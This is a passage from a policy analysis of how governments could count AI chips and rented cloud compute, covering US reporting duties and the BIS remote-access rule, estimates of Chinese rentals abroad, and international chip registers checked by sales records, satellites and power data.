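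Energy reports are most useful as a check on chip reports. If a company reports 10,000 H100s at a site that draws 60 MW, four times what those chips need, an auditor should ask what else is using the power.

### Laws in 2026

None of the main AI and data centre laws requires companies to count their chips. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of the most powerful models and concern safety plans and incidents. A 2025 Texas law covers new electricity users of 75 MW or more, about the size of the smallest H100 cluster the BIS proposal would cover, but it concerns their effect on the grid. The federal Chip Security Act would require checks on the location of exported chips, but not a count of chips at home.

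The EU's AI Act comes somewhat closer to requiring chip owners to report, because developers must document the computing power they used to train general-purpose models. They must also notify the European Commission when a model's training exceeds 10²⁵ operations. About 3,200 H100 chips running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed would take 90 days to complete a training run of that size. The notification therefore gives a rough idea of how many chips a developer used, but not who owned them or how many others the developer had. Finding out who rents computing power requires separate reports from cloud companies.

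### Objections to a reporting duty

Cost is the weakest objection to requiring large companies to report. BIS estimated that its proposal would take respondents a total of 5,000 hours a year. At $200 an hour, that is $1 million, about the price of 40 H100s. A first inventory by serial number would cost more, but companies already need many of the same records for warranties and accounting. The burden would be heavier for a university with a few hundred chips, which is a good reason to let sellers report for small buyers.

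Companies also worry about trade secrets, because a competitor could learn a great deal from a list of planned data centres and their chips. The size of an existing fleet is often less sensitive. CoreWeave publishes its power capacity every quarter, and Meta announced in January 2024 that it planned to buy 340,000 Nvidia chips that year. A rule meant only to measure the stock could drop the BIS proposal's questions about the next six months.

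The Defense Production Act generally bars officials from publishing what companies report, so outside estimators would benefit only if the government released totals. A precise total could reveal something about individual companies, because a few companies own most of the chips. Rounding the total to the nearest 100,000 H100e would help protect those companies and add an error of at most 50,000 H100e, which is small compared with the uncertainty about smuggling.

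A stronger objection is that the government would be creating a central list of AI chips and their locations, which would be a new and valuable target for foreign spies and saboteurs. Owners could keep the exact addresses themselves and give them to auditors only when needed. Owners and manufacturers could also use a secret key to turn serial numbers into codes. Officials would compare the codes and ask for the original numbers only where there was no match. The key is necessary because a thief could otherwise run every possible serial number through the same formula and recover the list. These precautions would reduce the damage from a leak, although officials would still hold sensitive information about the chips they were investigating.

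Critics of the Biden order argued that the Defense Production Act was meant for military supply, not for supervising AI companies. The act does explicitly allow the government to require reports for industry studies, and BIS has long used it for surveys. A one-off count of chips would fit that purpose better than ongoing questions about model safety. But many of the act's powers expire unless Congress renews them, and the maximum penalty for wilfully ignoring a survey is a year in prison and a $10,000 fine, which is less than half the price of one H100. A new law could set penalties in proportion to the unreported chips and would not depend on which president was in office.

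Companies could also avoid reporting by splitting their clusters among several buildings, unless the threshold counted everything a company and its affiliates own. An owner could still use shell companies to hide chips, but the manufacturer's list would show chips that nobody had reported. Satellite images could help auditors find larger sites. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a program that recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its test images but missed the four smaller ones. For sites with fewer than about 10,000 H100s, auditors would have to rely mainly on sales records and informants.

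An American law would also leave out foreign owners with no American parent. Nvidia says that government-supported projects outside the United States provided about 15% of its data centre revenue in 2025, mainly from customers in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Manufacturers' reports would show the first buyers of those chips, but not whether those buyers still had them. If these five countries introduced the same reporting duty and shared unmatched serial numbers, under their own laws or a treaty, they would probably shrink the residual more than lowering the American threshold would.

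## Finding out who rents computing power

Even a complete list of AI chips and their owners would not show who uses the chips. A company in Shanghai can send its data to a server in Malaysia, train a model there and download the result. A country's usable capacity is therefore its own working stock, plus whatever its organisations rent abroad, minus whatever they rent out to foreigners. Malaysian customs officers record a chip and its importer when it enters the country. If the importer later rents the chip to a Chinese customer, no goods cross a border, and trade statistics combine the payment with spending on other computer services.

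Rented capacity is also harder to define than a stock. A customer who rents 10,000 H100s for three months gets as much computing over a year as one who rents 2,500 for the whole year, but has four times as many chips for a single training run. An estimator should say whether a figure is a peak or an average. The gap between the two is smaller in Southeast Asia, where Chinese customers have reserved much of the planned capacity in contracts of five to seven years, according to *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

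### Between 670,000 and 9 million

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives the widest published estimate, that Chinese companies could be renting between 670,000 and about 9 million H100 equivalents of computing power. King calculated the upper figure by subtraction from Epoch AI's data on chip sales.

| Step | H100e remaining |
|---|---|
| All chips sold from 2022 to the end of 2025 | 20 million |
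| Remove sales to China and to companies that offer no cloud services | 16 million |
| Remove capacity set aside for leading American AI developers | 11 million |
| Sort through Nvidia's smaller customers, which Epoch AI groups as "Other" | 9 million |

In the third step, King removed data centres that opened as late as May 2026. Operators need three to six months to test new chips, so many of the chips in those buildings were sold in 2025 and are part of the 20 million.

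The result is a ceiling because it includes every chip that someone could rent out, whoever the customer is. Chinese companies could use all 9 million H100e only if banks, universities and every other country's AI developers rented nothing, and Google stopped using its own chips for its own products. The middle of the range isn't meaningful either, and King thinks the true figure is probably near 670,000, if press reports are accurate. The ceiling also covers only chips sold by the end of 2025, so it is already out of date.

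King based the lower figure on press reports of particular deals. Tan describes two such deals. The Shanghai start-up INF Tech used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia, and Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s. The Online Citizen's *ByteDance deploying 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia* (2026) describes a third, a plan involving a provider called Aolani Cloud. At 2.5 H100e per chip, the three deals total about 133,000 H100e, a fifth of King's lower figure.

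The true total could be below that lower figure, since reporters often learn of a deal before anyone has installed the chips. King refers to capacity in Malaysia that China "is renting, or will be renting". ChinaTalk's simulation gives a central estimate of about 1 million H100e and a 90% range that starts at 600,000. Reports can also be vague or wrong about the chip model. Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance are training models in Southeast Asia on H20s, whereas the deals above involve Blackwells. The model matters because 100,000 H20s are equivalent to 15,000 H100e, while 100,000 B200s are equivalent to 250,000.

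King writes that rentals could be adding more than 60% to China's computing power. That percentage implies a base of about 1.1 million H100e, close to Epoch AI's figure for chips owned by Chinese companies, excluding smuggled chips. The same rentals would add 37% to ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million H100e for the stock on Chinese territory.

In principle, an estimator could work out how much computing power China rents without relying on press reports, by subtracting China's stock from the capacity its workloads require. ChinaTalk suggests this use for its demand-side estimate, but the ranges are still too wide. Subtracting a stock of 1.4 to 2.7 million H100e from demand of 1.9 to 5.6 million leaves anywhere from zero to 4.2 million H100e of rented capacity.

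### What cloud companies know

Cloud companies could replace most of this guesswork with billing records. Heim and Egan point out in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* that standard billing already lets a provider measure and limit each customer's computing. For a large contract, the provider also knows which company signed and who pays, but it may not know who ultimately owns that company or whether the company is reselling the capacity.

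Providers know less about what customers do with the chips. Tan writes that they generally say they do not monitor workloads, partly to protect privacy, though they have the technical ability. They can often tell training from inference without reading any data, because training keeps many connected chips busy together for weeks.

Governments receive few totals for rented computing power. King knows of no provider that tells the public or the US government how much Chinese companies rent. ChinaTalk argues that without a customer-identification scheme for cloud companies, the US government cannot know how China uses computing power.

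Reports from a few companies would greatly lower King's ceiling. Suppose the largest American cloud companies own 7 million of the 9 million H100e and report that customers with Chinese parents rent 200,000. Even if Chinese companies rented all of the other 2 million, the total could not exceed 2.2 million. The reports would help less in determining whether the true figure is 600,000 or 1.8 million, because many of the known deals involve smaller providers in Asia.

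### The customer-identification proposal and the Remote Access Security Act

The Commerce Department proposed a customer-identification rule for American cloud companies in January 2024. Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, told Reuters that the United States was restricting exports of chips that foreigners could still use in American data centres, according to GZERO Media's *Enter the cloud wars*. The rule would have required the companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, including those who came through foreign resellers, and to report when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. It would have made it possible to count Chinese rentals, but because most customer records would have stayed with the companies, the department would have had to ask them for the count.

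The department does not appear to have finished the rule. It drafted the AI reporting duty to carry out Executive Order 14110, which is no longer in force. An order from President Trump's first term supports the identity checks, so the department could still revive that part.

Congress has approached the problem through export law. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network is not an export. BIS could have attached conditions about remote users to its chip licences, but according to Tan it had not historically done so. King reports that in 2026 licences for the H200 limited each Chinese customer to buying 75,000 chips, while the same customer could rent any number of the more powerful Blackwells.

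The Remote Access Security Act would extend the definition of an export to include remote access. An earlier version passed the House of Representatives in 2024 but stalled in the Senate. The House passed a revised bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Introl's *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill would let BIS require licences for cloud services and penalise providers that break the rules, whether their data centres are in Malaysia or Virginia. BIS would not have to use this power, as Tan notes, and the act would not improve estimates of computing stocks until BIS wrote rules under it.

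### Section 744.24

Without waiting for the act, BIS issued a rule in November 2026 that created section 744.24 of the export regulations, which controls remote access by controlling the chips. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The requirement applies even if an American company owns the data centre. BIS had in mind arrangements such as ByteDance's use of an Oracle cluster in Johor.

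"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, which is about 760 H100s, a little over 300 B200s or about 200 B300s. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwells are roughly seven times the threshold.

The published descriptions of the rule differ on whether the threshold applies to each customer separately or to all of them together. Wiley's lawyers refer to computing power provided to "an entity", Morrison Foerster refer to companies in the plural, and BIS uses both forms in its introduction to the rule. If the threshold applies separately, a data centre could rent 700 H100s to each of ten Chinese companies without a licence, but if it applies to the total, the centre would be nine times over the limit. Anyone who uses BIS's licence data will need to know which interpretation is correct, and BIS could settle the question when it revises the rule.

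A provider cannot stay below the threshold simply by dividing a cluster among several buildings. BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centres", which are sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one system. This should catch most large training runs, because chips in different buildings have to exchange data constantly to train one model. It is less likely to catch inference, because a Chinese company could run copies of a finished model in 20 unconnected data centres with 700 H100s each, and none of them would need a licence.

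Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the capacity that serves Chinese customers from the rest. If many do so, that capacity will be easier to count than it would be in a shared pool, where a Chinese customer may use different machines every day.

Whether the rule applies depends on what the supplier knows at the time of the transaction. Under US export regulations, knowing something includes being aware that it is highly probable, and a company cannot protect itself by deliberately avoiding the facts. Data centres and exporters must also investigate whether people or companies in the restricted countries own or control a customer, directly or indirectly. In effect, BIS has imposed customer identification on overseas data centres before American ones. But a careful check can still fail, and a supplier that was honestly deceived would not have needed a licence, so the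 transaction would be missing from BIS's records.

The duty continues after the sale. If a data centre in Thailand starts with local customers and later provides more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese company, its owner or operator needs a licence for the change of use. Data centres that were already providing that much when the rule was published have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Their applications could give BIS its first inventory of the capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad.

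The inventory will probably have gaps. An operator may drop its Chinese customers instead of applying for a licence, or keep serving them without one because it does not plan to buy American chips again. Some may fear that applying would be an admission that their earlier arrangements were illegal. Morrison Foerster says the rule contains contestable assertions by BIS about whether such arrangements were legal. If Chinese companies were renting 1 million H100e in November and BIS received applications covering 400,000, the other 600,000 could be below the threshold, exempt, cancelled or unlicensed. BIS would know about the 400,000 but would have no way to tell how large the total was.

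### What a licence reveals and what a report reveals

Under a reporting duty, BIS would require each provider to state regularly how much computing power customers from certain countries had used. The provider would not need permission to serve those customers.

| Question | Licence application | Regular report of use |
|---|---|---|
| When do officials find out? | Before access begins | After the customer has used the chips |
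| How much computing? | The amount planned or permitted | The chips and hours billed |
| Who is the customer? | Checked in detail, often with the planned use | Named, usually with less detail |
| What about small customers? | Missing below the threshold | Included if the duty covers them |
| What about customers who expect a refusal? | Unlikely to apply | Included, unless they hide their identity |

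The last row matters most for a national estimate. When officials refuse licences, they lose sight of customers who then look for another route. A provider that can keep a customer by reporting it has little reason to help it hide. Reporting would lose some of this advantage if providers expected BIS to use the reports to ban those customers later.

Licences are better for understanding individual cases. BIS can ask an applicant for contracts, ownership charts and technical plans, and it can require monthly usage figures as a condition of approval. A licence with that condition would combine most of the advantages in the table, but only for the customers BIS approves. BIS reviews these applications case by case, so how much it learns will depend largely on how many it approves.

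The November rule also contains two reporting duties. One requires monthly reports on chips sent to American companies in the five high-risk countries, but these reports need not show who rents the chips, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

The second reporting duty concerns commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that people see online. EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026) explains that Section 744.24 exempts capacity used exclusively for these systems if the required reports are filed. The exempt capacity could be large, because ByteDance and Alibaba both depend on such systems. The exemption also requires providers to check what customers are doing, since the same chips can recommend videos by day and train a language model at night. If the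 reports give chip models and hours, BIS could add the exempt capacity to the licensed total, which would otherwise understate China's rentals.

### Brokers, subsidiaries and parent companies

Every such record depends on identifying the real customer, which brokers make difficult. The Asia Business Daily's *China's AI Chip Import Blockade Solution*, citing the Wall Street Journal, describes brokers who arranged overseas computing for Chinese companies and took payment in Bitcoin to hide identities. One broker persuaded investors from Dubai and the United States to put 300 servers with H100s in Australia, then began processing work for a company in Beijing. At eight chips per server, that is 2,400 H100s, three times the new threshold. The data centre might have listed only the broker as its customer.

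Tan adds that customers can hide their owners behind shell companies, disguise their location with virtual private networks, and spread their work across several clusters. Providers could require resellers to identify their customers, as the 2024 proposal would have required for foreign resellers of American services. An auditor could then check whether the chip-hours a reseller bought match those its named customers used. If a reseller bought 10 million chip-hours and can document only 6 million, the auditor should ask about the other 4 million.

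Classifying customers by their ultimate parent creates a different problem. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* gives the example of Volvo, a Swedish carmaker that counted as Chinese under the AI Diffusion Rule because its majority owner is the Chinese company Geely. Counting Volvo's rented chips as Chinese makes sense for a total by ownership, but does little to help estimate what China's AI laboratories can train. A start-up with no Chinese parent that moved its headquarters from Beijing to Singapore would drop out of the Chinese total, even if its engineers stayed in Beijing. Reports should name both the customer and its parent, so that estimators can apply their own definition.

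Chinese-owned companies abroad can also own chips. Since 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply those outside the United States, apart from the disputed gap after BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule. Suppliers need no such licence for those inside the United States because, as Tan points out, a sale to a company operating there is not an export, even when its parent is foreign. A Chinese company's Californian subsidiary could therefore own thousands of H100s that count towards China's stock by ownership but appear in no export record. A domestic reporting rule could reveal these holdings if it required chip owners to name their ultimate parent.

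If a Malaysian company buys chips and leases them to Alibaba for most of their working life, renting is almost the same as owning. An estimator who combines a list of Chinese companies' data centres with a list of rental contracts could count such chips twice. Matching the lists by site and chip model would reveal most of the overlap.

### Where the customers may go

American data centres are the largest gap in section 744.24. The regulation covers exports and later transfers abroad, and BIS says it targets foreign data centres. A Chinese company that loses its capacity in Johor could try to rent the same chips in Virginia. Tan had warned in May that restricting only foreign rentals would encourage this, though Chinese companies have probably preferred to rent in other countries because American agencies can collect intelligence more easily in the United States.

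This preference complicates the case for cutting off access. US law lets intelligence agencies obtain information from American cloud companies about foreigners outside the country, so Chinese customers may reveal more about their work by using American clouds than they would at home. The government keeps secret how much it learns this way. If it learns a lot, banning rentals would deprive it of some of its best evidence about Chinese AI, although outside estimators would notice no difference.

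Governments that host the data centres have little information of their own. Malaysia introduced permits in July 2025 for high-performance American AI chips that leave or pass through the country, according to EconoTimes. A chip that stays in Johor needs no such permit, even if it serves a Chinese customer. Singapore's government is discussing the scope of the American data-centre chip rule with Washington and looking for ways to preserve trusted access for legitimate businesses. China's Commerce Ministry has threatened countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). These could include telling Chinese companies not to answer questions about their ownership, which would make it much harder for foreign providers to check their customers.

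Privacy is a reasonable objection to some forms of monitoring, but a weak objection to counting rented chips. SemiAnalysis complained that the Diffusion Rule would have forced cloud companies to track what customers did on clusters of 10,000 or more chips, which would have effectively outlawed services that hide a customer's work even from the provider. A national estimate requires only the customer's parent company, the chip model, the number of chips and the hours, all of which a provider can take from contracts and bills. The provider could report totals by country and let an auditor check a random sample of accounts. Enforcing the recommender exemption is more intrusive because it requires verifying the workload.

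Section 744.24 would not cover foreign providers that switch to Chinese chips to avoid these checks, and estimators would have to adjust their counts. If Huawei sells an Ascend chip to a Malaysian data centre and a Chinese company then rents it, the chip is already in the figure for China's domestic production, so adding it to the rental figure would count it twice.

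## Obtaining and testing other governments' figures

A government can force people to disclose what they own only if it has power over them or their property. The US government can fine an American cloud company that hides its chips and stop sales to a Malaysian one, but it cannot make Alibaba list the chips in its Chinese data centres. Complying might also break China's Data Security Law of 2021, which bars organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement agencies without official permission.

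The US government can read the statistics that other governments publish, ask allies for their records, demand reports in return for chips, or negotiate an exchange of declarations. Only the last could produce a full list of the chips in China, and it would need the Chinese government's agreement.

### What China counts and why its total could be wrong

Chinese officials can collect much more than they publish. Companies that sell data centre services need a telecoms licence and have to file annual reports, but those that build data centres only for their own use do not need the licence. Under rules issued in 2023, officials reviewed the energy use of new projects expected to consume at least 5 million kilowatt-hours a year, enough to run about 390 H100s continuously. Customs officers record legal imports, and Beijing decides which H200s may enter the mainland.

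The industry ministry does not break down the published total for AI computing power by chip model, owner or site, so outsiders have no list they can sample to check the total.

Chinese officials have several reasons to overstate the country's total computing power. In October 2023, six Chinese government bodies set a national target of more than 300 exaflops of computing power of all kinds by 2025. A local official who has promised a large computing centre gains little by reporting that half its chips are not yet installed. A high total would also support the argument that American export controls have failed.

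Governments and operators also have reasons to understate their computing stocks. Operators may leave out smuggled chips, and Beijing may leave out military data centres. If an agreement capped each country's computing power, a government that declared a low stock would have room to add more chips. If the agreement instead set each country's limit as a percentage of its existing stock, a government would gain by overstating its stock until negotiators had fixed the baseline.

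Errors in opposite directions can make a total look more accurate than it is. If ChinaTalk's count for Chinese territory is right, officials could have reached the official figure for December 2025 by omitting every smuggled chip and overstating the rest by 18%. That figure would be within 12% of ChinaTalk's full count, even though both parts of it were wrong.

### Allies' records, and reports in return for chips

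Allied governments can help most with goods that their own companies sold. Taiwan could obtain TSMC's invoices, South Korea Samsung's records of memory sales, and the Netherlands the sales records of ASML, the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing chips. These records show what went into China's stock but not what is still working there. Confidentiality laws may stop a government from passing on a company's data, so allies would need an agreement that permits it.

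Access to chips can give countries that want to import them a reason to report. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that producers, sellers and resellers report every transfer of the most advanced chips to a registry, with random audits. Countries outside the agreement would have restricted access to those chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would have chipmakers and their factories declare production volumes, specifications and sales to an international body. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest that if governments could verify how exported chips were used, American companies might be able to sell to countries that the US government now restricts.

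Such a bargain would probably work better with Malaysia, whose data centres depend on Nvidia, than with China. Beijing has reportedly left hundreds of thousands of H200s waiting in Hong Kong, so offering more of them is unlikely to persuade it to disclose much. Offering Blackwells might, but it would also enlarge the stock that Washington wants to measure. Reports made in return for new chips would not cover chips already in China or those that Huawei makes there.

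### A register of clusters above 16 H100s

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, describe in detail how countries could declare their chips to one another. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers advanced AI an extinction risk, and want the United States and China to lead a worldwide halt to its development. They acknowledge that the political will for a halt does not exist. But countries could use the same kind of declarations for a much less ambitious agreement, such as a limit on the size of national stocks.

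Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each country would submit a list of every cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s. The list would include the location, type and number of chips, the connections between them, and serial numbers where available. Countries would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips. They would keep counting broken chips until the agreement's technical body certified that they had been destroyed. These rules would remove much of the error that resale and scrapping cause in a count of chip owners.

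Scher and colleagues chose the threshold of 16 H100s partly because that many chips would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, the level above which they propose banning training. Few individuals would have to register, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The separate memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes also covers groups of weaker chips. Fourteen of the original H20s, with 96 gigabytes each, would exceed it even though their combined computing power is only about 2 H100e.

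Each country's authorities would test the register by comparing it with the previous few years' sales records from chipmakers, server makers and distributors. Foreign inspectors would check samples of these records, visit sites and interview staff.

Countries would have to compare records to identify smuggled chips. A server smuggled from Malaysia to Shanghai would appear in the records of sales to Malaysia and, if its owner reported honestly, in China's register. By matching serial numbers, governments could count smuggled chips instead of estimating how many there are. But the owner would be admitting to having chips that reached China in breach of American rules, so honest reporting would probably require an amnesty. Scher and colleagues also suggest that governments buy chips from their owners, including broken ones at a lower price.

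Sales records are a weaker check on Huawei's chips, because the Chinese government could hide a cluster by telling Huawei to leave the sale out of its records. For new chips, the plan adds monitoring at the factories that make or package processors and memory. Inspectors could not use this monitoring to count Ascend chips that Huawei had finished before they arrived.

The register would probably be incomplete when it was due. Scher and colleagues expect authorities to identify clusters above 10,000 H100e on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. They allow two years for the rest. In their model, most chips are registered early because a few large clusters contain most of them. But the model uses a curve fitted to known clusters, and hidden clusters may follow a different pattern.

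A council made up initially of the United States and China would approve "challenge inspections" of suspected undeclared sites, and its decisions generally require consensus. If that rule applied to sites in a member's own territory, either country could block an inspection at home. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty's executive council vote to stop it.

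### Comparison with nuclear material and chemical weapons

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares a chip registry to nuclear material accounting. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses this method to check that countries have not diverted uranium or plutonium to weapons. Inspectors calculate a balance for each site and period:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

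Suppose a country starts the year with 1 million declared chips, adds 400,000, exports 50,000 and destroys 30,000. It should have 1.32 million at the end. If inspectors count 1.3 million, 20,000 are missing.

Chips are easier to count than nuclear material because they are whole units with serial numbers. Plutonium in a reprocessing plant is often dissolved in liquid, so operators have to measure it, with some error each time. If a plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, a 1% error is 80 kg, ten times the 8 kg that the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. For chips, a mismatch between the count and the records means that chips are missing or that someone made a mistake in the records.

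Missing chips also matter less as time passes. An AI chip typically lasts only a few years, whereas plutonium stays usable in weapons for decades. If a country hides 200,000 H100e and its declared stock doubles every year from 2 million, the hidden share falls from about 9% to about 1% in three years.

Missing chips are harder to find than missing nuclear material, because nuclear material gives off radiation, while a chip in a warehouse looks much like other computer equipment. Chips are also in far more places. The IAEA monitors a little over 700 declared facilities, using about 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, whereas a register with a threshold of 16 H100s would include university server rooms and small companies as well as large data centres.

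The formula does not reveal chips that a country hid before the first count. If the 200,000 hidden chips never entered a declared site, the balance would be zero every year. Baker and colleagues describe how, for this reason, the IAEA separately assesses whether a declaration is correct, meaning the listed items are as described, and whether it is complete, meaning nothing is missing. Inspectors can check random serial numbers to test whether a chip register is correct, but they need evidence from outside the register to test whether it is complete.

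Physical evidence can expose an omission in a government's declaration. In 1992, North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on one occasion, but inspectors analysed samples from the site and concluded that it had separated plutonium several times. Chips leave no comparable physical trace, so inspectors counting them would depend more heavily on sales records and witnesses.

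Libya declared its chemical weapons in 2004, and inspectors verified what it had listed. They learned of hundreds of undeclared shells filled with mustard agent only after the 2011 revolution, when the new authorities reported them. Years of successful inspections at declared sites were therefore weak evidence that the declaration was complete.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is still a useful model because most AI chips, like most industrial chemicals, belong to private companies. Its members must declare some civilian chemical plants as well as weapons. Congress passed a law in 1998 requiring American companies to comply, and BIS collects their declarations. BIS would probably handle American chip reports too, so it already has experience gathering sensitive business information for a treaty.

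Countries that agreed only to limit their stocks could avoid the most intrusive monitoring. Baker and colleagues point out that verifying such a limit requires declarations of ownership and a search for undeclared clusters, but no information about what the chips compute. Companies would not have to show inspectors their models or data.

### What satellites and power records can reveal

Outsiders can use satellites to look for undeclared data centres, because AI chips produce a lot of heat and large sites need distinctive cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten examined how this evidence weakens as sites get smaller.

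| Chips at the site | Power | Typical cooling | How it looks from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | Unusual for a building of about 2,000 m² |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled units | Similar to equipment on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Small outdoor units | The whole site can fit in a 12-metre container |

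A cooling tower on a small building is good evidence of a data center because few small buildings have one. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US survey in which 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 m² had a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. They conclude that sites with about 10,000 H100e are mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them, and that detection becomes much harder below that size. They cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e.

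The limit of 10,000 rests largely on one test of Joshua Clymer's program for recognising data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 MW but missed four smaller ones, with capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Four sites are too few to show that it always misses small data centres, since a program that finds half of them would still miss all four about 6% of the time.

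Koopmanschap and Barten do not give the total sample size or the number of sites above 10 MW, so the perfect result for those sites is also hard to interpret. If there were 20 of them, a program that normally missed one in ten would have a 12% chance of finding them all. Intelligence agencies may do better than either result suggests, because they have sharper images and can combine them with other evidence.

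Epoch AI had located sites holding only about 15% of known chips, but it was looking for the largest sites, not every site. It starts with news reports, permits and company documents, then confirms the details with satellite images. In one example from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the researchers read that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, searched images of the county and quickly recognised the company's buildings. In China they would probably find fewer public documents to guide the search, and the owner of a secret site could avoid a familiar design.

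In 404 Media's *researchers are hunting america for hidden datacenters*, Epoch AI warns that data centres below 100 MW, which it considers small, could add up to significant computing power. A single site just under that size could run roughly 70,000 to 100,000 H100s.

An analyst comparing such a map with a government's register would first have to match the sites. On its *data centers* page, Epoch AI counts buildings with the same owner or operator as one data centre if they are less than about 10 km apart, even if no network connects them. The register that Scher and colleagues propose would list clusters, so one data centre on the map could correspond to several entries.

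Electricity records provide separate evidence. Steady power use day and night can point to an AI data centre, but paper mills, aluminium smelters and cryptocurrency mines show the same pattern, so inspectors would have to visit suspicious sites. Scher and colleagues suggest checking all aluminium smelters in case someone has converted one into a data centre. Foreign analysts would need the local power company's records, and an owner could avoid appearing in them by generating electricity on site.

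More efficient chips will weaken this method. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites an estimate that computing performance per watt rises 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, a 10 MW site that holds 10,000 H100e today could hold about 41,000 in three years without using more electricity.

Searches for large buildings could also miss enough chips to cause a large error in a national total. Satellites might not reveal any of 100 hidden sites with 5,000 H100e each, but together those sites would hold 500,000 H100e, about three-quarters of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggled chips.

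People who work at hidden sites could reveal them if they had a safe way to talk. Baker and colleagues note that construction workers, maintenance staff, suppliers and finance departments would all know something about an undeclared cluster. They suggest regular visits by selected employees to an office that foreign inspectors control, because a government could monitor the employees' phones and computers. Every visit would last the same length of time, to make an informant harder to identify. A government might still be able to choose staff loyal enough to keep the secret.

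### Tracking chips instead of buildings

Scher and Thiergart argue that inspectors should concentrate on chips because buildings are too easy to hide. They worry that a country could train a model across 20 sites with 5,000 chips each instead of one site with 100,000. A state might accept the extra cost, for which they use 30% as an illustration. Each site would use about 6 MW, and satellites can't reliably detect sites that small. Small sites matter for a national total even if they aren't connected, because their chips still count toward the stock.

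Most data centres have little to do with AI. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that other uses account for more than 80% of data centre electricity. Inspecting every large data centre would waste time and could expose classified government networks that contain no AI chips. New AI chips, however, come from fewer than 20 advanced factories, so inspectors could record them before they spread to thousands of sites.

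The low-tech version of the plan could start without new hardware. Countries would report which data centres have AI chips and how many, and inspectors would look for a random sample of those chips. Cameras could then show whether anyone had removed the chips. Location verification, in which chips send signed replies to distant servers, could later replace some visits.

Tracking works much better for new chips than for those already sold. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) expects that countries would need a "census" of existing chips, based on manufacturers' records and any government registries. It suggests a fairly low threshold for registration because the registry would be cheap to manage. In China, however, many existing chips were smuggled in or made domestically, so foreign manufacturers' records alone would leave large gaps. Scher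 and Thiergart recommend monitoring data centres too.

### Whether export controls discourage disclosure

A Chinese company with smuggled chips has a reason to hide them while American export controls are in force. Investigators could use serial numbers to trace its suppliers, and the US government could then cut off those suppliers or the company itself. Even a lawful owner might worry that a detailed list of its chips would help American officials decide what to restrict next.

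The Top500, a supercomputer ranking that owners enter voluntarily, offers some evidence for this concern. China had 228 machines on the list in November 2019 and 63 in November 2024. In April 2021 the United States put several Chinese supercomputing centres and chip designers on the Entity List. China also never entered two of its most powerful machines, which outside experts believed were running by 2021. Fear of exposing suppliers to sanctions is a plausible explanation, but the owners may have had military reasons for secrecy, and export controls may have left China with fewer new machines to enter.

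China has nevertheless continued to publish its total AI computing power under American controls. These totals do not identify suppliers or buyers, so publishing them carries little risk of sanctions. The two cases suggest that controls discourage detailed disclosure much more than the publication of national totals.

Supporters of export controls can cite the Cold War as evidence that a country under controls may still disclose what it holds, though a difference between missiles and AI chips weakens the comparison. The United States and its allies restricted exports of semiconductors and other technology to the Soviet bloc through a body called CoCom, yet the Soviet Union agreed to inspections of missile sites in 1987 and to exchange the locations of its strategic weapons in 1991. Soviet officials could disclose a missile's location without revealing who had helped them evade CoCom, whereas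 a list of AI chips would expose both the stock and the smuggling.

Controls can also make verification easier. Scher and Thiergart argue that concentrating chips in fewer countries reduces the number of governments that have to take part. This would help with a worldwide agreement, but China's cooperation would be just as necessary. Washington could also offer to relax a restriction in return for a verified list of chips, though Beijing would have little reason to accept if it expected Washington to use the list to impose new restrictions.

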